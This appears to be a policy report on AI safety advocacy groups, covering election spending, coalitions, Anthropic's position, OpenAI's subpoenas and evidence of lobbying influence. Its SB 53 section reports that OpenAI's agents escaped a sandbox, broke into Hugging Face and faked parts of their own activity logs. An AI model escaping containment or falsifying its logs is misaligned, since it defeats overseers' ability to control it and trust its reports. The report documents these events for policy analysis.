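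Leading the Future discloses less about where its money goes. According to Birnbaum (2026), Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission had sent more than 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence. This would let the committees hide which firms made their advertisements. Sledge later put the total sent through these companies at more than $30 million.

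The safety side's best reply is that it was responding to a threat and would have lost if it had held back. A candidate under attack from an $8 million campaign needs help before the primary, whatever the faults of the campaign finance system. This justifies the spending but doesn't justify hiding its source. Public First Action could ask its large donors for permission to name them, though some might refuse and give nothing, especially if they work for companies that would object to the donation.

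Campaign Legal Center objects to both networks. It argues that large AI donors drown out ordinary people, whatever policies those donors favour, and calls for better disclosure, stricter rules on spenders' independence from candidates, and an end to unlimited election spending. The Lever, as reported by Common Dreams, found that all five members of the House Democrats' AI commission had received unusually heavy support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors. Foushee co-chairs that commission, so safety advocates who distrust the industry's support for its members would find it hard to argue that their own allies' $1.6 million was not also meant to gain influence.

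### Anthropic's interest in the outcome

Anthropic's critics say it wants regulation to hold back its competitors, and that Amodei warns about AI while building more powerful models. Anthropic replies that its concern is genuine. When it announced the July gift, it argued that transparency, which several states already require, is no longer enough for the most capable models. Amodei has proposed letting governments stop the release of dangerous systems, including Anthropic's own.

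Anthropic can still gain from a rule it already mostly follows, as it did with SB 53. But the heaviest duties in the state laws fall only on large developers, so the competitors most affected would be companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, which can easily afford an audit. The charge that these laws shut out small rivals is therefore fairly weak. It would be stronger against a system that required a new company to get a licence before it could earn anything.

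There is commercial rivalry on both sides. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president was among Leading the Future's largest donors, though the company says he gave in a personal capacity. WYSU (2026) describes the contest as partly one between companies. If a candidate receives help from Public First, opponents are likely to call it Anthropic's money, and the condition on the company's gifts will be difficult to explain in a 30-second advertisement.

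Public First and Anthropic also agree on major questions. Public First opposes federal preemption of state AI laws, and Amodei has called such preemption "too blunt". This agreement does not by itself show that Anthropic bought Public First's position. Public First would show its independence more clearly by campaigning for a candidate or bill that Anthropic opposed.

### Making AI a party issue

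The most practical objection to election spending is that it could divide the parties over AI before Congress has passed anything. Democrats won in November partly by campaigning against technology billionaires. Representative Greg Casar has urged Democrats to reject money from "AI billionaires", a phrase that could cover some of Public First's donors as well as Leading the Future's. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) quotes Bores saying that an alliance with the worst parts of the industry is "just kryptonite for a campaign". Republicans who watched colleagues lose to such campaigns might decide to support safeguards, or conclude that AI safety is a Democratic cause.

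Guardrails Alliance takes the partisan side of this argument. Thomas says that Republican leaders and the Trump administration are at odds with public opinion, so Democrats should boldly take the opposite position. She can point to the president's opposition to binding rules, which no safety group caused. Some Democrats complain instead that attacks on members of their own party could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate. That risk did not arise with Gomez, because a Democrat replaced him, but it would in a closely divided district.

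Public First has responded with a Republican super PAC and a $15 million conservative project. These are expensive ways to keep allies in the president's party, and the early results were poor, since several of the Republicans it supported lost. But a federal law will still need Republican votes in the Senate. Hunt, speaking for Leading the Future, similarly said that anyone serious about regulation needed "a broad coalition".

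Hunt's advice also suits his side because opponents of a bill can stop it in either chamber or with the president's veto, while its supporters have to win at every stage. Leading the Future can therefore get much of what it wants from a few grateful senators, even after a bad election. It has said it will spend again in 2028, and Guardrails Alliance has said it will oppose the candidates the industry supports.

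## Cooperation, duplication and conflict among the groups

Guardrails Alliance wants Democrats to win votes by opposing the president on AI, while Public First spends millions of dollars on Republicans. No central body settles such differences. Each AI safety group chooses its own work, so many groups work in some arenas and almost none in others.

In the grid below, "main" marks an arena where a group puts much of its effort, and "some" marks occasional work. A dash means the group has done little or nothing there in public.

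| Group | Congress | States | Public | Elections | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | Main | – | Some | Some | – |
| Encode | Main | Main | Some | Some | Some |
| Secure AI Project | Some | Main | Some | Some | – |
| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | Main | Some | Some | – | – |
| Future of Life Institute | Main | Some | Main | – | – |
| ControlAI | Main | – | Some | – | – |
| PauseAI US | Some | – | Main | – | – |
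| MIRI | Some | – | Main | – | – |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Main | – | Main | – | – |
| Public First Action | – | – | Some | Main | – |
| HIC | – | – | Main | Some | – |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | – | – | – | – | Main |

Eleven of the twelve groups try to reach the public and nine approach Congress, but only four have worked on state bills and two have gone to court. The clearest duplication is that ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety each run a software tool for writing to legislators. Encode and the Secure AI Project do much the same work in the states and hired the same law firm in Nebraska. The groups' visits to Congress overlap less than the grid suggests, because ARI asks for audits and ControlAI asks for a ban. Aides who meet both may still be unsure which group represents the field.

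Few groups work on what happens after a law passes. New York's new AI office will be able to write regulations, and companies will presumably try to influence them, but none of these groups focuses mainly on state agencies. Few people check whether companies obey the law, either. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, had a single employee, its founder Tyler Johnston. Public officials have stronger tools, and California's attorney general has served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, Zvi reports.

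### Joint letters and shared people

Encode organises more joint letters than most of the groups. It led five in the about six weeks before the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, and together they represented more than 150 organisations and 850 parents. In July 2026, Encode and another nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, gave organisational support to the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. In it, 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the government to slow the automation of AI research, according to The Stanford Review.

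Some people hold posts in more than one organisation. Brad Carson leads ARI and co-founded Public First, and Connor Leahy runs both ControlAI's US work and Conjecture, the AI company from which ControlAI grew. The news site Transformer often reports on these groups, and its *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* discloses that the Future of Life Institute funds the site's publisher.

The groups have also filled a gap together. Safety activists, donors and Anthropic employees discussed for some time how to counter Leading the Future before Carson's super PACs appeared, according to Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C.*

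### What outside partners gain and dilute

Child-safety groups have been the AI safety groups' most useful partners. On 28 June 2025, Encode, Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance led more than 140 organisations in a letter against the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn publicised the letter three days before the Senate adopted her amendment to remove the moratorium. The alliance brought Encode the support of parents and a Republican senator, and gave the child-safety groups an ally with lobbyists in Washington. Encode's press releases, including *New open letter raises the pressure on OpenAI to answer key questions* (2025), show that Common Sense Media also praised SB 53.

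The partnership shifted the debate towards sexualised chatbots and social media feeds, which opponents can exploit. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let states keep their laws protecting minors but override their rules on catastrophic risk. A senator could therefore grant all of the child-safety groups' requests without granting any of Encode's.

Labour groups joined the safety groups over a different grievance. In August 2025, the Midas Project and the campaign Not For Private Gain, whose lead authors include Encode's Nathan Calvin, worked with EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 philanthropic, labour and nonprofit organisations, to organise a letter to OpenAI. The coalition gained the signatures of Nobel laureates, and the safety groups gained partners who had already written to California's attorney general. The letter's seven questions mostly concern the nonprofit's powers,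 its directors' finances and the limits on investors' profits, so good answers to them would not ensure that OpenAI's models are safe.

Conservative populists give safety groups access to the president's voters. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes a split in which parts of Trump's base fear that the corporations he favours will damage the economy. An alliance with AI scientists adds authority to their case against big technology companies. But Bannon's hostility to China is hard to reconcile with the treaty that some safety groups want.

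Faith groups have mostly contributed signatures and speakers, such as the pastors who signed the letter to Trump and the clergy at the Pro-Human Assembly. In return, they gain expert support for the view that machines should not replace people. The drawback is that such broad agreement is vague, and a legislator who endorses a declaration with 33 principles commits to very little.

### Whether Anthropic is an ally

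On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety declared in a published statement titled "MisAnthropic" that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." The statement's signatories accuse Anthropic of winning trust with a reputation for safety while retreating from its promises, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*.

Critics point out that Anthropic revised its risk management policy in February and dropped a commitment to pause development on its own if its safety measures fell short. They also see a move towards recursive self-improvement in the company's filing for investors, which described a "virtuous cycle" of Claude models helping to build their successors. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile newsletter article, lists Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Nate Soares of MIRI and the leaders of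 ControlAI among the signatories.

Public First, by contrast, has accepted $40 million from the company.

The Center for AI Safety also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. Whether that is true depends partly on what counts as weakening. In 2024, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. The Center's Action Fund, which sponsored the bill, could fairly see this as an attempt to weaken it. A sponsor who mainly wanted the governor's signature might have seen the amendments as a concession needed to win a frontier developer's support.

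Encode has both worked with Anthropic and argued with it. Anthropic supported SB 53, but a federal bill it had drafted leaked in October 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts that it was better than no law, because it would override so many state laws. Dario Amodei replied publicly to Encode's Nathan Calvin during the argument that followed the leak.

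Mowshowitz traces the wider disagreement to how hard people think AI safety is. If a careful company can solve the problem with methods like Anthropic's, helping that company makes sense. If the problem is much harder, even the most careful developer is building something it cannot control. Groups also have to consider funding, since attacking Anthropic may lose them donations from its newly rich employees, while taking the company's money will make it awkward to criticise the company the next time it weakens a promise.

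### Whether modest laws block stronger ones

Sneha Revanur of Encode described SB 53 as a "common-sense consensus". ControlAI will not support a policy that leaves the extinction risk from superintelligence in place, and people who share its view worry that legislators will pass a transparency law and decide that no further action is needed.

There is some evidence for their view in New York, where Governor Hochul replaced most of the stricter RAISE Act with text modelled on SB 53. California's compromise had given her a ready alternative. Illinois is evidence for the other side, because its legislators adopted much the same text and added audits. Encode itself had defended the stricter New York bill, arguing that courts already understood standards such as "unreasonable risk". It was evidently willing to accept a transparency law but did not consider one sufficient.

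One commenter in the online discussion *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* groups ControlAI, PauseAI and the protest group Stop AI together as supporters of a moratorium, but notes that they disagree about what to do once they have won one.

### Whether to talk about extinction

ControlAI tells lawmakers directly that superintelligence could kill everyone. When Encode defended the RAISE Act, it talked instead about single incidents that might cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 100 deaths or injuries.

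*Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reports a study which found that voters cared more about lost jobs and deepfakes than about catastrophe, and advocates who avoid the subject of extinction can cite it. Those who raise the subject can cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, reported in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026).

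The two findings are compatible, because people can believe in a danger and still vote based on concerns about their jobs. Talk of extinction also lets opponents call advocates "doomers", a label Steve Bannon felt he had to reject on stage even while calling for curbs on AI.

### Whether to join the fight against data centres

ControlAI stays out of campaigns against data centres. The argument for joining them is that they have angry local supporters and a record of winning.

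But these campaigns attract opponents that a safety group would not otherwise have. On 22 September 2026, two Republican committee chairmen asked the Treasury and the IRS to investigate whether tax-exempt groups with Chinese ties had paid for opposition to data centres. Their letter cites a report that links one socialist party to 21 campaigns in 14 states, affecting nearly $24 billion of proposed investment. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026) adds that OpenAI had banned a cluster of accounts, probably run from China, that posed as Americans and blamed data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI did not claim that ordinary opponents were directed from abroad. Still, a charity that joined such a campaign would risk questions about its donors.

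It could also lose allies in the labour movement. A steamfitters' union local, whose members might build data centres, warned politicians that they could lose its support if they opposed construction.

Staying out of disputes over data centres gives AI safety groups only partial protection, because Trump has grouped the two warnings together. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes a post in which he claimed that the people who say AI will destroy the world and data centres are bad for the neighbourhood are the same people who earlier said climate change would destroy the world.

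### Do radical groups make moderate ones look reasonable?

Activists often defend a confrontational group by arguing that it makes moderate groups look sensible. Scholars call this the positive radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested it in two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate.

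Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers randomly varied whether the first group had a moderate or a radical agenda and whether it used moderate or radical tactics. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which was moderate. In the climate experiment, a radical agenda meant ending all fossil fuel use within a year, and radical tactics included damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

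| Average support for the moderate group | Animal rights (1,116 people, 7-point scale) | Climate (1,656 people, 100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| After reading about moderate tactics | 5.01 | 69.31 |
| After reading about radical tactics | 5.25 | 73.15 |
| Difference in standard deviations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The effect on support for the moderate group is real but small. It came from radical tactics, while a radical agenda made no significant difference in either experiment. Radical tactics also reduced support for the group that used them, from 3.94 to 2.99 in the animal rights experiment, a loss four times as large as the moderate group's gain.

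These results count against the common hope that calling for an AI ban will make moderate proposals, such as ARI's audits, more popular. ControlAI and MIRI make sweeping demands but pursue them through briefings, books and draft treaties. Radical tactics such as stone-throwing might make moderate proposals more popular, but the groups reject violence, and even then the benefit would go to a moderate organisation and not necessarily to its bill. In the study, radical tactics did not change participants' views on wider animal rights issues.

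Members of Congress may react differently from survey participants. A legislator who has just heard a request for a ban might be relieved to hear a request for audits, but nobody has tested this.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design also favoured a positive result, because participants read about one group straight after the other and could easily compare them. They suspect that the effect would shrink or even reverse if opponents persuaded people that the two groups were really one. Other evidence is mixed. Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* summarises two other experiments, and the moderates' gain was not statistically significant in the second. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found in *The Activist's Dilemma* that extreme protest reduces popular support for a movement.

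The protest groups have already had to defend themselves after violence. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes how reporters questioned both groups after someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's San Francisco house in April 2026. In a separate incident, OpenAI locked down its offices after a senior member of Stop AI allegedly made a threat. Both groups condemned violence, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* PauseAI US added that it had never worked with Stop AI. But PauseAI had organised a protest the year before with the person Stop AI named as making the threats, which shows how hard it is for a small movement to keep its factions separate.

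PauseAI has since quarrelled internally over tactics, and the wider organisation has withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US. In *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a commenter summarises the case for confrontation made by Holly Elmore, who runs the American group. Elmore thinks that companies find polite criticism too easy to ignore in an emergency, that an angry exchange can start to change someone's mind, and that public call-outs bring in donations and recruits. The commenter was not persuaded that any of this makes a pause more acceptable to the public.

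### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin's home, and Encode also received one. At least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company received similar demands, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

OpenAI issued the subpoenas in Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop the company from becoming a for-profit. The court had accepted Encode's brief on whether the change would serve the public interest, as *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied* notes. Several of OpenAI's nine requests concerned Musk's possible role in founding, funding or directing Encode. Others were much broader, covering the identity of every funder and all documents and communications about SB 53, which legislators were still debating.

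Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reprints the requests and both sides' statements. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, found it odd that a safety group would side with Musk and wanted to know whether competitors were paying for the criticism. He called subpoenas routine and said lawyers normally start with broad wording and then narrow it. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53.

Calvin answered that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to its staff, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Johnston's Midas Project received a subpoena although it had filed nothing in the case. He would gladly have told the company that he had no money from Musk, but he objected to handing over what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had talked to.

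OpenAI had some grounds for asking about Musk, since it had accused him in court of harassing the company, but that does not explain the request about SB 53. Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had campaigned with some of the recipients, thought it highly unusual to subpoena a nonprofit for filing a brief, and pointed out that Encode's brief had already disclosed its funding. A more innocent explanation is that aggressive lawyers wrote the requests without close supervision from OpenAI, but Kwon defended the requests instead of offering that explanation. His colleague Joshua Achiam wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

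Newsom signed SB 53, and OpenAI learned little from its inquiries. Encode's lawyers objected and handed over no private communications, and Kwon conceded that most of the company's questions were still unanswered when the period for gathering evidence closed. A magistrate judge had meanwhile blocked further inquiries into Musk's offer to buy OpenAI and any role Meta had in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

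The subpoenas still strained the groups that received them. Encode had three full-time employees at the time, and Calvin called it the most stressful period of his career. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reports Johnston's complaint that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project after reading about its subpoena. But a subpoena did not stop Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology from suing OpenAI a year later.

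### The campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026, allies of President Trump offered a different theory, that effective altruism was behind the groups. After Coxon's resignation and the calls for a slowdown from company leaders, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that David Sacks described organisations tied to the movement as a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

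A memo by a Trump political adviser then circulated in the White House. The adviser named Dario Amodei as one of the builders of the effective altruist network and accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families", a jibe at its interest in animal welfare. Amodei denies being a member, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, does not identify as an effective altruist. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that some of the president's allies saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics.

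Some of the connections are real. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, once led Open Philanthropy. But effective altruism has no leader. Zachary Robinson, who heads one of its main organisations, told AFP that he saw the attention as a chance to explain the movement better (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

Forlini suggests that the attacks may have backfired, because public fear of AI seemed to grow after they began. The Politico poll alone cannot settle this, since it measured fear at only one point in time, and Coxon's warnings, which were spreading in the same weeks, could also have increased it. The greater danger for the groups is in Congress, where a Republican who might support an audit bill now has to consider whether colleagues will associate it with shrimp welfare.

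The MisAnthropic statement made the single-network theory harder to maintain, because some groups in the supposed network were attacking the company at its centre. The Dossier accounted for this by dividing "doomers" into those who want Anthropic to control AI and those who want to stop AI development, and arguing that both want to take power away from ordinary people.

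## Telling whether lobbying changed anything

AI safety groups usually describe their influence by counting meetings, messages to lawmakers and laws they supported. These counts don't show what lawmakers would have done without the group. A bill that Encode sponsored might have passed anyway, and a representative who met ControlAI might already have been worried about AI.

The best way to tell whether lobbying changed anything is to choose at random whom to contact, as researchers did in experiments on donors' access to Congress and on phone calls to Michigan legislators. AI safety groups choose whom to lobby for political reasons, so anyone judging their work has to rely on weaker evidence.

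### Five measures of influence

The table starts with the measure that proves least.

| Measure | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | In about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time ControlAI staff met 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 offices | Whether anyone changed their mind |
| Public support from a lawmaker | 125 British lawmakers signed ControlAI's statement | Whether they would do anything that cost them votes |
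| Text in a bill | California's legislature listed Encode and the Secure AI Project among the sources of SB 53 | Whether lawmakers would have written much the same text themselves |
| A changed vote | The Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws after Encode's coalition campaigned against it | Which senators, if any, the campaign persuaded |
| An enforced law | No known penalty under SB 53 so far | Whether the law makes companies more careful |

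The measures near the bottom matter more, but a single group can claim less credit for them. ControlAI alone decides how many offices to approach, but a governor, an attorney general, outside experts and perhaps an accident will all have played a part by the time a state fines a company.

Activity counts can also overlap. Torchbearer Community, an activist network that works with ControlAI, counts 140,000 messages that the two groups sent to lawmakers together, so ControlAI's total probably includes most of them. A high count does not guarantee success either, since the Center for AI Policy ran out of money after more than 400 meetings with congressional offices.

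A changed vote is the hardest of the five to document, because somebody has to show that a lawmaker had planned to vote the other way. The moratorium vote provides little evidence that lobbying changed votes, because it was so lopsided and the moratorium had so many opponents.

### ControlAI's record in Britain

The most detailed assessment of any of these groups covers ControlAI's work in the British parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In it, lgonza and a co-author asked whether 125 signatures in 16 months was a lot, using data from ControlAI's impact report, website and staff.

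ControlAI began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts and about three advisers. By 5 May 2026, it had held more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the other legislatures.

The assessors compared this record with those of eight other British campaigns. The table omits two of them because they recruited councillors or voters. Its last column divides each campaign's yearly rate by the assessors' estimate of how many staff worked on parliament.

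| Campaign | Lawmakers recruited | Per year | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 in 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate bill) | 246 in 5.5 years | 45 | 22 to 45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 in 12 months | 87 | 17 to 29 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 in 3.5 years | 118 | 6 to 12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | 50 in 3 years | 17 | 8 to 33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 80 now, over 130 at its peak, in 15 years | 5 to 9 | 1 to 3 |
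| Results UK (international development) | 375 in 40 years | 9 | 1 to 2 |

The assessors concluded that ControlAI's campaign was among the fastest and most efficient they had found. They said it had started without any of the advantages the other campaigns had, such as founders inside parliament, celebrity supporters or existing public concern. They considered more funding for ControlAI among the most cost-effective options for anyone who takes extinction risk seriously.

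ControlAI's speed is impressive, but the claim about its efficiency depends on whether Zero Hour had one or two staff working on parliament. If it had one, it recruited more lawmakers per person than ControlAI did. Long-running campaigns also look slow on this measure because they recruit the most willing politicians first and then spend decades maintaining relationships.

ControlAI had some advantages that the assessors did not count. Its advisers could show politicians the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Politicians who signed the campaign statement were asking the government to deliver "on its promise" of binding regulation, so those from the governing party could sign without opposing their leaders. The campaign statement did not include the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI ultimately wants.

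The assessors acknowledge five limits:

- They cannot separate ControlAI's method from its skill in using it.
- Signatures are not policy.
- Some politicians might have reached the same view without a briefing.
- They could not confirm that this was the world's first such coalition of lawmakers.
- Speed of recruitment is only one part of effectiveness.

The second limit is that they counted signatures and staff but never estimated what a policy change would cost, which undermines their advice to donors. All eight comparison campaigns were also well known and fairly successful, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a campaign gathers signatures quickly and then fails. The two that contributed most to national change, the Big Ask and the People's Pledge, had large public campaigns behind them.

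ControlAI achieved more than signatures. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The House of Commons had not considered it by early May. ControlAI mostly briefed ordinary members of Parliament, while AI companies and their allies had at least 530 documented meetings with ministers, who control most British legislation.

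Both assessors belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI commented on a draft. The assessors disclosed this and invited criticism. Their figures would still be more convincing if someone outside the network had collected them.

### Money and the status quo in Washington

Famous lobbying victories are a poor guide to how often lobbying works. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues instead drew a random sample of 98 federal issues. They picked organisations from lobbying disclosure reports, giving the most active a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each which issue they had worked on most recently. The sample therefore ranged from trade with China to how much Medicaid paid social workers in nursing facilities.

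The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, then followed each issue for about four years. They identified 214 "sides", or sets of people who wanted the same outcome, and 2,221 leading advocates. About 40% of those advocates were government officials.

Little changed on most issues. According to Chicago Reference's description of the book, 60% of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Defending existing policy was one of the best single predictors of winning.

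Money predicted so little partly because rich and poor groups often worked on the same side. Another reason may be that existing policy already reflected earlier victories by powerful groups, who then only had to prevent change. According to a review from the Cato Institute, money also bought groups a place in the debate even when they did not win, and the concerns of poor people hardly reached Congress.

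Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) tries to reconcile this result with research by the political scientist Martin Gilens, which found that the positions of powerful interest groups do affect policy. It argues that total spending on each side cancels out, while a small top tier of established groups still gets much of what it wants. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues return to the 98 issues to ask whether the winners are still winning and whether business has strengthened its position, but their abstract does not give the answers.

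Being outspent may therefore hinder AI safety groups less than having to change existing policy. Their clearest victory in Congress, over the moratorium, preserved states' existing power to make AI laws. The frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois are now existing policy too, so companies that want Congress to override them have the harder task of changing it.

The comparison is limited because the data predate super PACs and few of the issues studied attracted as much attention as AI did in 2026. A weak overall link between money and results also doesn't mean that a group with no money can win.

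### Why Congress turned to AI in September 2026

Process tracing is a way to investigate an event that nobody can repeat. The investigator lists rival explanations, works out what evidence each would have left and checks the dates. The surge of interest in Congress in September 2026 has three obvious explanations: years of advocacy, the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September.

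Some of the activity began too early for either shock to have caused it. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their draft bill in June, and the text of the AI Kill Switch Act dates from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. Representative Greg Casar had already learned about extinction risk from a book by two MIRI researchers. But Trahan cited the hacking abilities of an Anthropic model as a reason for acting, so this early work did not come from advocacy alone.

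Other officials acted after the break-in but before the resignation. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and attorneys general from other states wrote to OpenAI about the attack. On 4 September, three state legislators who had written frontier safety laws asked AI companies to agree on a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Bill Foster met Hakeem Jeffries the same week to discuss a special House committee on AI.

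The pace picked up the day after Coxon resigned. The Hindustan Times report describes proposals that Wednesday for a new federal regulator, a special session of Congress and urgent talks with China. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, but they asked about the Hugging Face attack, which had become public almost eight weeks earlier. The resignation seems to have revived interest in the attack. Part of the delay may also be because Congress usually spends August away from Washington.

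A resignation alone was probably not enough to cause the surge. Anthropic's lead safeguards researcher left in February, before the break-in, and no comparable surge followed. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Coxon's warning was unusually stark and spread much further.

*Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, from the commentator's newsletter AI Central, instead traces the whole week to the break-in and argues that AI companies then wrote much of the response to suit themselves. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and dropped its opposition to four California bills, which could have encouraged lawmakers on Wednesday. Anthropic's chief executive published his essay calling for a slower pace on Friday, too late to have encouraged them.

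The best explanation is that Congress paid attention when it did because of the break-in and the resignation, and that some of what it had ready came from earlier work by advocates and lawmakers. A Progressive Policy Institute commentary on Baumgartner's study describes this pattern, in which years of stalemate end suddenly and whoever has prepared benefits.

The effect of the advocates' preparation is less certain. Nate Soares of MIRI found that lawmakers that month were asking basic questions, apparently for the first time. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, thought most politicians had never heard from an AI researcher. If years of briefings had reached most of Congress, its members would probably have known more.

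The groups could help settle the question by publishing dated lists of the offices they briefed before 16 July. If those offices were no more likely to act in September than similar offices they had not briefed, advocacy probably contributed little beyond the bills. The comparison would have to match lawmakers by party, committee and earlier interest in AI, because groups tend to approach people who already care. Early drafts and emails would show who supplied the text of each bill. Messages between Coxon and the nonprofits could test the suspicion that they coordinated, which Coxon denies, but coordination could not explain what officials did in August.

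### What California has done with SB 53

A signed law is useful only if it changes what companies do or what the government knows. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and so far there is little evidence that it has done either.

The first public accusation of a breach came within six weeks, when the Midas Project said OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk.

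OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its framework's wording ambiguous and admitted that it had no definitive test for that ability. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

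The dispute exposes a weakness in a law that lets companies write their own rules. A company that fears penalties has a reason to write vaguer rules, because they are harder to break.

The Hugging Face break-in tested the duty to report incidents. Because nobody was injured, the break-in was reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI and the incident demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but it arguably did not apply because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, not their honesty. Arnold and Llerena considered the higher risk of catastrophe hardest to show. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the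 exception more broadly, as excluding the whole incident.

On 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Later that month, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This strengthens the case that the agents deceived OpenAI, but does not by itself show a higher risk of catastrophe.

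Scott Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, thinks the audits in SB 1047 could have helped prevent such incidents. Both men have an interest in that conclusion, and neither can show how OpenAI would have behaved under a law that never took effect. The governor's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated. OpenAI asked that August for an amendment requiring monitoring of models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

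California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found.

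The suit is poor evidence that SB 53 works. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. California had both before the safety groups began lobbying there. SB 53 may still help indirectly, because a prosecutor can compare a company's conduct with the specific promises in its published safety framework.

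Officials also have few independent ways to discover a violation. ARI had warned that California would depend on press reports and tips from staff, and the late amendments to SB 53 reduced the number of people who can safely give them. San Francisco Public Press reported that the governor's experts had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in, but only because OpenAI let them, and they agreed to cover just 18 days and not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

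Some of this could improve as California officials decide how to apply SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues (2026), lists choices the state still has to make, including how detailed safety frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws, so they would not judge it only by the number of penalties.

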